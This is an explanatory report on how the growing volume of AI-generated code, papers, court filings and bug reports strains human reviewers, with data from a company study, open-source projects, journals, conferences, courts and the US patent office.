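Users can often choose a current model's effort level. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* that Fable 5.1 used about 78,000 output tokens per task at its highest setting and scored 53 on the company's general index. The next setting down used 61,000 tokens for the same score, and the lowest used 22,000 and scored 47. These totals include reasoning, so a lower setting doesn't necessarily give the reviewer less to read.

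Models that perform equally well can differ greatly in how much they write. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score with 27,000 output tokens per task. OpenAI trained Astra to include only context that matters and not to repeat information the task doesn't require.

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the tests, including the analytical quality of long projects, but worse on presentation. It also scored about 45 points lower than Sol on a version of the GDPval tasks, which use a chess-like rating system. On the usual chess scale, that gap means judges would prefer Astra's work about 44 percent of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work, not because it wrote more concisely.

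### When a longer answer is quicker to check

Doubling the length of a report doubles the cost of reading it, but not always the cost of verifying it. The earlier report contained 100 factual claims and cost $452 to read and verify. If the extra 10,000 words only repeat those claims, the total rises by 8 percent to $487. If they add new claims at the same rate, the total doubles to about $900.

Some additions can save more time than they take to read. Suppose the model adds 2,000 words showing where in each source the evidence for each of 100 claims appears. Reading them takes a little over eight minutes. If they shorten each check from five minutes to four, the reviewer saves 100 minutes, and saving just five seconds per claim would make up for the reading time. The additions help only if the reviewer still opens the sources, because a model can also write a convincing explanation for a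 false claim.

No published experiment seems to have timed reviewers on the same work with and without such explanations. In *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but the correlation doesn't measure how quickly a lawyer could check those answers. Accuracy also didn't require very long answers, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with answers of about 990 words, less than half as long as Sonnet 4.6's.

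## What happened to code review when AI began writing the code?

The reviewer of a pull request reads the lines a programmer wants to add or remove, works out what the change is for, and looks for mistakes. They also judge whether the change fits the rest of the program, because the team will have to maintain it. They can then approve it, ask for revisions or reject it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that teams also rely on review to spread knowledge of the program, train newcomers and enforce rules. A team that reviews less can lose these benefits even if no more bugs get through.

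### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

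Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests before they had the tools. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI. They set the change against that of colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. This method is called *staggered difference-in-differences*, because people started at different times. In its basic form, the model is

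log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + *β*₂ × Postₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer *i* in month *t*, and *α*ᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, Post is 1 after the order, *β*₁ is the effect of adopting AI, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the remaining variation. A stricter version replaces Post with a separate term for each month, which accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday or a new model. The regressions used the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted AI.

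The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. In the stricter model, a developer's output rose about 12 percent at first and kept rising with use, to 46 percent above the earlier level. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 percent. Developers also chose how much to use AI, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output.

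The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The developers seem to have written more code, although the records don't show how useful it was or how much more software the company released.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

By April 2026, the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

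The increase was larger when counted in lines. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At Kemerer and Paulk's recommended limit of 200 lines an hour, reviewing one developer's monthly output would have taken 26 hours in early 2025 and 63 hours in April 2026. If developers shared the reviewing equally, it would have risen from 16 to 39 percent of each developer's 160-hour working month. The time actually needed is lower because some of these lines are deletions or belong to files that need little inspection.

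Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a week and can review 120. At the company's growth rates, those numbers would rise to 310 and 180, and the backlog would then grow by 130 a week. After ten weeks at those levels, 1,300 pull requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than seven weeks for review.

Delays begin well before arrivals reach capacity, because pull requests come in bunches and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, which assumes random arrivals and review times, the average time from submission to decision is

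*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number that the team can review in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. With 100 arrivals and a capacity of 120, *W* is a twentieth of a week, or two working hours. With 115 arrivals it is eight hours, and with 119 it is a full week. A 19 percent increase in arrivals thus makes the wait 20 times as long. Real teams don't work as a single queue, but their delays also rise steeply near full capacity.

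Long waits for review also waste work. Ronacher notes that many pull requests can no longer be merged after a while because the rest of the program has changed. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests.

A team that can neither add reviewers nor reduce submissions can let changes wait, spend less time reviewing each one, or merge some without human review. In the example, to keep up with 310 pull requests, the team would have to cut the time per review by 42 percent or skip human review for 130 of them.

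### What gave way at the company

The company did some of all three. He and colleagues distinguish reviews with a written comment from *silent approvals*, in which a person accepts the change and writes nothing. The last two columns of the table combine their percentages with the growth in volume. These figures are approximate because the two may not start from the same months.

| | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the start | Number at the end |
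|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100%** | **100%** | **100** | **310** |

The share of the code with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Within months of the order, AI reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did, though these figures don't measure how good the AI reviews were.

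By these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The company's capacity for review with written comments therefore hardly changed per reviewer, and almost nine in ten of the additional pull requests got a silent approval or no human review. Some changes need no comment, so a silent approval may still follow a careful reading, and half of all pull requests received one even before the order.

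The researchers measured how long after the first commit it took for 90 percent of merged pull requests to be finished. This time rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall time fell because more changes bypassed the queue for human review, some of them through automatic approval, and not because reviewers got faster.

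By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. Pull requests with that label took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjustment for size. They drew about 9 percent more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework.

### Did the code get worse?

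If reviewers were letting more bad code through, we would expect more *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, but pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8 times, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total. After merging AI-authored work, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by about the same amount. This suggests they were busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

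He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that were merged as essentially flat. It fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, but the unmerged share rose by two-thirds, from 9 to 15 percent. With 3.1 times the volume, that means about five times as many unmerged pull requests. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality once approvals have become easier to get.

The researchers give several reasons these measures could miss harm. The company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall simply because there are more pull requests of other kinds. Neither measure counts failures that customers experience, or code that works but is hard to change later. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, and without the company's records of reported bugs, nobody can tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

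The study may also have ended too early to count some faults, because a revert requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change, which can take months. AI-authored pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the study ended. The results are therefore good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weak evidence against a slow one. They also come from an unusually favourable setting, with generous budgets and many new programs. In code collections created before 2022, the estimated gain from AI was only 12 percent and not statistically significant.

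### What practitioners say

Approval records don't show why reviewers behave as they do or how teams adapt. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software professionals and surveyed 50 graduates of their Swiss university. The accounts are specific, but the sample is far too small to represent the industry, and one interviewee later became a co-author.

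A software architect estimated that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. An engineering manager described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for months without enough review. The team eventually threw away a substantial feature and rebuilt it. Another engineer said such code was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why."

These teams responded with what Stolze and Strässle call *layered supervision*. They write down design decisions and conventions for the AI system before it starts, and automated checks reject code that breaks the rules. People then focus on the overall design and on whether the team could diagnose a failure. The architect said two thirds of the work now goes into refining the specification. People read more closely when more is at stake. A short-lived prototype may need no line-by-line understanding,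 while a change to a live database needs someone to understand every statement. Two of the five interviewees worried that this kind of oversight would be hard to keep up, particularly for less experienced developers. Of the 50 people surveyed, 23 wanted help with standards for reviewing AI-written code.

Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and used an AI model to extract claims from a random sample of 3,100. They then built by hand a theory from these claims, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers have not tested it. Some of the texts come from companies selling review tools, and some may themselves be AI-written.

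The central claim is that coding agents can make software better or worse, depending on how skilled a team's reviewers are and how the team organises review. Several of the links describe how review can fail. Reviewers with a higher load look less closely and miss more faults. Polished code makes this worse because it looks safe, and AI-written code often comes with no explanation of its design, so the reviewer has to guess what it was meant to do. Distrust of AI has the opposite effect, because suspicious reviewers read more slowly and find more faults.

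Practitioners also describe a vicious circle in which skimming one change makes developers worse at reviewing the next. Developers learn a program partly by reviewing changes to it, so if they skim, they build up *comprehension debt*, a growing gap between the code they rely on and the code they understand. The same happens if they check only the overall design, however carefully.

One finding from the same researchers seems to contradict the company's experience. In a sample of public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But these projects had started out merging much of their agent output unchecked, while the company had reviewed nearly everything. Also, for 40 percent of the agent-written pull requests,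 the only person who examined the code was the one who had set the agent to work. If that person counts as the author, much of this review wasn't independent.

### Open-source projects and strangers' code

A company can tell its own developers to slow down, but open-source projects traditionally accept pull requests from anyone, and the *maintainers* who review them are often volunteers. A stranger can now produce a plausible change in minutes, but the maintainers still have to evaluate it and, if they accept it, maintain it.

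*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for submissions that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. It found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026. The total is a minimum, since many maintainers reject such work without using the word. Only 76 projects had any, and two of these accounted for 42 percent of the total. Nearly 98 percent of the submissions were closed without being merged, half of those within about six hours.

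Most of these pull requests were small. The median one changed 37 lines, which would take 11 minutes to inspect at 200 lines an hour. But some submissions fixed faults that could never occur, and others duplicated work already under way, which a maintainer can only find out by checking the rest of the project. In 117 cases, the only reason maintainers gave for rejecting the code was that it looked AI-generated. Rejecting code for that reason saves time, but it may also exclude good work.

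A popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, according to an estimate by the Open Source Security Foundation's technology chief in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and some now get hundreds at once. If each takes two to eight hours to review, a hundred reports take 5 to 20 working weeks. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of submissions.

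Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular projects, and found that 83 percent allow or encourage AI-written code and 15 percent forbid it. About two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as testing the code or being able to explain it. The most common defence against bad submissions is to close them with little or no review, and the second most common is to ban the people who send them. Some projects instead limit the number of submissions. Kilo Code, a coding tool, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time.

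A small number of projects have stopped taking code from strangers. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes several whose maintainers use AI heavily themselves. OpenAI's coding agent Codex accepts outside code by invitation only. The web browser Ladybird still welcomes bug reports and testing but no longer takes public pull requests. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for each new contributor. In 2026, GitHub added settings that let any project turn off pull requests or limit them to approved people.

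These projects don't always object mainly to the quality of outside code. A maintainer who understands a problem can often have an agent write the fix in less time than it takes to review someone else's. Steve Ruiz, whose drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all outside pull requests, asked in an article by the analyst firm RedMonk, "why would I want someone else to write it?" Ladybird gave different reasons. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* quotes the project's founder as wanting a tighter process and clearer security before the first test release.

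Other maintainers have found that outside contributions are improving. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of pull requests to SwiftTerm, the terminal library he maintains, now involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw were mostly wrong, but over the past year they have become roughly right. As submissions improve, maintainers spend less time on bad ones, though someone still has to tell the good from the bad.

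Restricting outside contributions also does little to stop attacks that come through trusted accounts. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that the malicious code in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from the accounts of trusted developers. Restrictions can give maintainers more time to review insiders' work, but this helps only if they use the time that way.

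The limits may also reduce the number of reviewers in the long run. Maintainers have usually started as strangers who sent in a small fix, learned from the review and gradually took on more responsibility. Robles and German warn that a project can look healthy for years after closing this route, because a few maintainers with good agents can sustain or increase its output. The shortage would show only when one of them leaves and nobody else knows the code well enough to take over.

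## What happened to journals, courts and other institutions that read documents?

Journals, courts, publishers and the teams that handle reports of security flaws now receive many more machine-written documents than in 2023. Open-source maintainers can refuse code from strangers, but a journal that refused papers from strangers would miss much of the new work it exists to publish, and a court has to hear people whether or not anyone vouches for them.

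### The rise in research papers

Journals received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before, according to *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026), which draws on data from the manuscript system ScholarOne. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were 33 percent higher than a year earlier. For every paper they accept, editors now turn down 2.49 without sending them to reviewers (*desk rejection*), up from 1.69 in 2022.

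The company that sells ScholarOne published these figures and takes the rise in desk rejections as a sign that much of the extra work is weak. That is only partly convincing, because editors also reject papers when they can't find reviewers. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) reproduces a letter in which a journal wrote that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace." Nobody had assessed the rejected paper, a survey of software practices in biology. Turner had himself reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months.

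Computer science conferences review papers much as journals do, and many have grown faster. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference on the mathematics of computation, gives figures for several of them. STOC's own public list of submissions later reached 1,665, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years.

| Conference | Increase in submissions over the previous year |
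|---|---|
| SODA 2027 (algorithms) | 50% |
| ITCS 2027 (theory) | 66% |
| AAAI 2026 (artificial intelligence) | about 100% |
| STOC 2027 (theory) | about 110% |
| ICLR 2027 (machine learning) | 200% |

AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Since submissions only doubled, the number of papers per committee member fell from about 1.6 to 1. A conference can add reviewers quickly, but expertise doesn't triple in a year, and some reviewers hand the work to a model. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, 22.5 percent of surveyed reviewers who were under a ban on AI admitted using it, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026).

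### How much of the growth comes from AI?

The best long record of submissions comes from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*).

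Submissions to arXiv grew by almost 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,700 more than that, which is nearly four fifths of the increase since 2024 and a rough estimate of how many papers AI has added. The estimate could be too high, because AI has also become a more popular subject to study, or too low, because some authors were already writing with AI in 2024. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled, according to the journalist 闻乐 (2026).

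Submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 to 20,000 in one year, then reached 60,000 the next. ICLR points out that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the work. A field with many newcomers and few experts runs short of reviewers even if no one uses AI.

### Weak papers and good ones

Moderators at arXiv complain that the new papers include "thin" ones with little in them and "salami" ones that split one piece of research into several submissions. Other weak papers take longer to recognise. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there." Clumsy writing used to warn editors early on, but when AI polishes the prose, they have to read far enough to find the gap in the argument.

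Better papers wouldn't solve the shortage of reviewers, because somebody has to check a promising paper to the end, while an editor can reject a hopeless one after a page. STOC expects more mediocre submissions, but also papers that make real progress on important problems and that their own authors don't understand. Even if all 1,665 submissions were excellent, its committee of 99 would have about 17 papers per member if only one person assessed each, and several people normally do.

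### Formulaic papers from public health data

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the data. A researcher can pick one factor, such as a vitamin level, and one illness, such as depression, test whether they are related, and write up the result using a template. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) found 341 papers of this kind. An average of about four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

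The count for 2022 was already eight times the earlier average, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Software for downloading the data and companies that sell ready-made papers probably started the increase, and language models made it easier to continue. Suchak and colleagues suspected AI but could not tell which papers it had helped to write.

Reviewers who read these papers one at a time miss their main weakness. By the usual statistical standard, a test of two unrelated variables gives a "significant" result 5 percent of the time. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs can expect about 50 such results, and each would make a respectable-looking paper. The reviewer of one paper doesn't see the other 999 tests. When Suchak and colleagues looked at 28 papers on depression together and corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the associations remained significant.

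Some publishers now ask authors to confirm such findings in a second, independent dataset. This means more work for the author, who has to find the data and repeat the analysis, and it filters out many chance results. It also excludes careful researchers who study something that only one survey has measured.

### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent decisions that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the judge, who imposed a fine of $5,000. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed around 700 decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material by the end of 2025. It includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

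The opposing side and the court both have to check a citation, so each false one takes up at least two readers' time. If each citation takes two minutes to look up, confirming that all 27 in a brief exist takes nearly an hour, and finding out whether they support the argument takes much longer. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), about nine of 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the decisions didn't exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute had found the brief persuasive until he looked up its citations. He ordered the law firms responsible to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs.

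Courts don't always compensate people harmed by false filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were false. The court had checked the quotations itself, at public expense, and it awarded the other side nothing because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the problem.

Because courts can't limit people to a few lawsuits a year, they rely mainly on penalties. Some judges also require lawyers to certify that a person has checked any AI-written text, which honest lawyers would have to do anyway. Fines may deter lawyers, who could also lose their licence, but many of the people who file invented citations have no lawyer. They often can't pay a fine, and may not know that the model could be wrong. Severe penalties could discourage some of them from bringing a valid claim.

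### Bug reports and books

Bad reports can make a reward for finding security flaws too time-consuming to run, as the data-transfer tool curl shows. From 2019, the project paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. More than 15 percent of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5 percent were in 2025. Maintainers therefore went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to more than 20. If a report takes two hours to read, the low end of the range given earlier, the reading time for each real flaw rose from about 13 hours to more than 40.

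The curl project ended its payments for bug reports in January 2026. This removed the motive for sending guesses in bulk, but honest researchers also lost their pay, and those who did the work for a living had reason to look elsewhere. Yet in the spring of 2026, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said that a large volume of competent reports had largely replaced the bad ones and was taking up hours of his day. After reading a good report, the maintainer also has to fix the flaw it describes.

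Book publishing has grown just as quickly but puts less strain on reviewers. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025. The average new book attracted fewer readers, although some moderately successful ones did better than similar books had before. Amazon doesn't have an editor read every self-published book, so the burden falls on customers who buy a bad one and on authors whose work is harder to find. In 2023 it limited each self-publishing account to three new titles a day, but that still allows more than a thousand a year and affects hardly any honest authors.

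### Limits on the number of submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month, while keeping an earlier limit of three in progress at once. Rejected papers still count, because they take up moderators' time. Moderators are volunteers who check that each submission is genuine research in the right category, without reviewing it in full. Even at five minutes each, September's papers would have taken about 3,400 hours to check, a month's work for 21 full-time staff. Those papers also led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the monthly limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

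arXiv's limit on submissions per person did not immediately stop the growth in submissions. In October arXiv received 42,152 papers, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge by, and the number might have been higher without the limit. But a limit per person does not prevent growth in the number of people submitting. Large groups can also get around it easily by taking turns, because it applies to whoever uploads the paper, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) notes.

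Other limits count every author on a paper:

- STOC 2027 allows five submissions per author.
- ICLR 2027 allows 20. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded that number the year before.
- The *American Journal of Political Science* allows three in any 12 months, with a fourth on request.

Submissions to the American Journal of Political Science had risen 19 percent in a year, and one scholar had sent in six manuscripts in four months. The journal's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) defends a limit of three submissions per author on the grounds that the editors know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there in a year. That is a good reason to think the journal will lose few papers it would have accepted, but it doesn't show that the limit is harmless, since an author with four good papers still has to guess which three the reviewers will like.

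These limits make it harder for prolific authors to submit, whether or not their work is good. They can also hurt junior researchers who have submitted nothing else. If the head of a laboratory has used up the allowance, a student whose paper carries that person's name can't submit it. ICLR set its limit at 20 to avoid this, although its organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many papers. Separate limits can also conflict. Under STOC's rules, every paper had to go to arXiv by 2 November. Someone working alone on five papers could send arXiv two in October and two more in the first days of November, but had to post the fifth by September.

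The scientist Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that, under arXiv's rule, volunteers' time rather than the pace of research determines how much science enters the record each month. A person with good tools may produce three sound results in a month. This is a real drawback of the rule, though it usually means only a delay, because the author can wait or post the paper elsewhere. Limits also encourage authors to combine small pieces of research into one longer paper, which gives moderators fewer files to open but leaves reviewers with nearly as much to read.

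### Fees in money and in work

IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced a $100 fee per paper for 2026 and waived it when none of the authors appeared on any other submission. The fee would pay for two hours of review at $50 an hour. It is also about ten times what the 10,000-word report in the first example cost to generate, so it makes sending in dozens of papers in the hope that one gets through much more expensive. Well-funded laboratories can easily afford it. The honest authors it deters are those without grants, especially in countries where $100 is a large part of a month's salary. The waiver protects them only if neither they nor their co-authors submit a second paper.

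The Association for Computational Linguistics limits growth in submissions to growth in the supply of reviewers. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each submission must include the name of a qualified person who will help with reviewing. One person can support at most two submissions and may have to write up to ten reviews in return. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any remaining reviewing capacity, and the organisers reject those not selected without reading them.

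This rule is hardest on newcomers. Of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38 percent, or roughly 6,500, came from authors with no publication record that the organisers could find. Exempting one paper per newcomer would have been kinder, but most of these authors were submitting only one, so nearly all would have qualified. A newcomer can ask an outsider to do the reviewing and vouch for the paper, but people without contacts in the field are the least likely to find one. ACL Rolling Review plans to match newcomers with mentors and to accept reviewers with other kinds of experience.

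### Checks on identity and reputation

ICLR allows each author only one submission that has no author qualified to review. About 20 percent of its 2026 submissions, or 4,000 papers, fell into this category. Organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. An author's record therefore helps to predict quality. But if that lower rate were 15 percent, 450 of the 3,000 reviewed papers would have been good enough to accept, and ICLR describes many of the accepted ones as excellent.

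The rule is also unfair to established researchers from other fields, whose publications don't count. And it could lead newcomers to offer co-authorship to qualified reviewers who had done none of the work. ICLR has asked people to report this.

The Decoder reports that arXiv takes review articles in computer science only with proof that a journal or conference has already accepted them. This shifts the reading to the journal's or conference's reviewers, who may be just as busy, and delays surveys that would have been most useful early.

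Penalties for carelessness make it riskier to submit bad work without making it harder to submit good work. Authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but doubted that arXiv could police it at such a scale. The rule still depends on someone finding the false references, and an honest author could be suspended for a year because of a co-author's carelessness.

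The computer science conference STOC has dropped author anonymity, partly to make authors stand behind their work and partly to make suitable reviewers easier to find. All submissions are public, including rejected ones. This openness does little harm to careful authors unless reviewers are prejudiced, in which case unknown researchers lose the protection that anonymity gave them.

### Tests of whether the authors understand their work

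An editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) picked ten papers headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. TMLR reports that most of them couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. Because these papers were already failing, we can't infer from this how common the problem is among all submissions.

From January 2027, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) will require some authors to pass an interview before their papers receive full review. According to the journal's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), an automated system will ask the questions, following established principles of educational testing. This will take much less of editors' time than interviewing authors themselves, but cheating may be easier, since an author at home could ask a model for the answers. The journal will also expect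 more ambitious papers, and will regard a paper as a class project if a few generic prompts could produce it. That may reduce the number of submissions, but reviewers will probably need longer for each one.

STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it. Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would take about 700 hours. Reviewers can watch the video if they suspect that the authors don't understand the paper, and may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

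For an honest author, a plain recording takes perhaps an afternoon. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished recording for an earlier conference, but STOC doesn't ask for polish. The people most at risk are those who know their subject but present it badly because they are nervous, have a speech impairment or are working in a second language. They can ask for an exemption but have to explain why to the committee's chair.

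An interview or a video tests the author rather than the paper. An author may fluently explain a proof that contains a mistake, or be unable to explain a correct proof that a model found. STOC is willing to lose papers of the second kind because the conference is also a place for researchers to learn from each other, and they learn little from a speaker who can't answer questions. The proof might still be worth having, but another researcher would have to work out why it is correct.

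## What happened in earlier cases when submissions outran reviewers?

Reviewers were falling behind long before language models existed. The US patent office, a telecommunications regulator, mortgage companies, a scientific publisher and email users all received more documents than they could read. The outcome depended on what had made the documents easy to produce, how much review there was, what suffered when reviewers fell behind, and whether anything restored the balance between submissions and review.

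### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. Before granting one, an examiner must search earlier patents and scientific papers, known as *prior art*, to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious.

Patent applications have never been cheap. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, put the average cost at $20,000, including lawyers and fees, while the examiner's 18 hours would cost $900 at $50 an hour. Applicants could refile a rejected application for about $5,000, as many times as they liked. Applications rose from 190,000 in 1994 to 270,000 in 1999 and about 527,000 in 2024.

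The time examiners get for each patent application has hardly changed. They now get 20 hours on average, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. An examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for a satellite communication system. The patent office gives examiners 1.25 credits for their first decision on an application and at most 0.5 for a later one. Some applicants take advantage of this difference by rewriting their claims after the first rejection. One examiner described having four hours to judge what was in effect a new application.

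Examiners told GAO that the patent office cares more about output than quality. In the office's own checks, 84 percent of patents met all four main legal requirements in 2023. At that rate, about 58,000 of the 365,000 patents granted in 2024 would have failed at least one. According to Lemley, courts invalidated 46 percent of the patents whose validity they ruled on, but litigated patents are not a random sample of all patents.

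Applicants also waited longer for a first decision. The average wait rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 in January 2025, according to AGA (2026), an association of government accountants, and the backlog grew from 576,000 applications to 838,000. The office then required more work from each examiner, cut training and expanded its use of AI search tools. In *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, GAO found that the backlog had fallen to 756,000 by August but the wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent. The share of examiners leaving each year had risen from 2.9 percent in 2020 to 7.6 percent. GAO doubts that the office can return to its 2020 backlog before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

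### The argument for reviewing patents lightly

Lemley argued that light review was the right choice, because most patents never matter to anyone but their owners. At most 2 percent lead to a lawsuit, and he guessed that about 5 percent are litigated or licensed for a royalty. Nearly two thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. When a patent does reach court, the two sides may spend thousands of hours arguing over whether it is valid.

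He estimated what would happen if examiners spent 36 hours on each application instead of 18:

- Applicants and the office would spend $5.85 billion a year instead of $4.33 billion, an increase of $1.52 billion.
- If the office granted 10 percent fewer patents, the $2.62 billion spent each year on lawsuits and licensing would fall by $262 million.

That is about $5,500 more per application to save about $950. Even if the extra hours removed 46 percent of the patents that end up in lawsuits and licences, the saving would be $1.21 billion, less than the cost. Lemley concluded that the money would be better spent in court, where it would pay for over 1,000 extra hours on each disputed patent.

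The weakest figure is the 10 percent, which Lemley had to assume. Frakes and Wasserman later measured how examiners' decisions change when a promotion leaves them less time per application, and found that they grant more patents. If all examiners had as much time as junior examiners at grade GS-7, the office would grant nearly 20 percent fewer patents. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, they conclude that longer examinations would pay for themselves. Doubling the time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million, according to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

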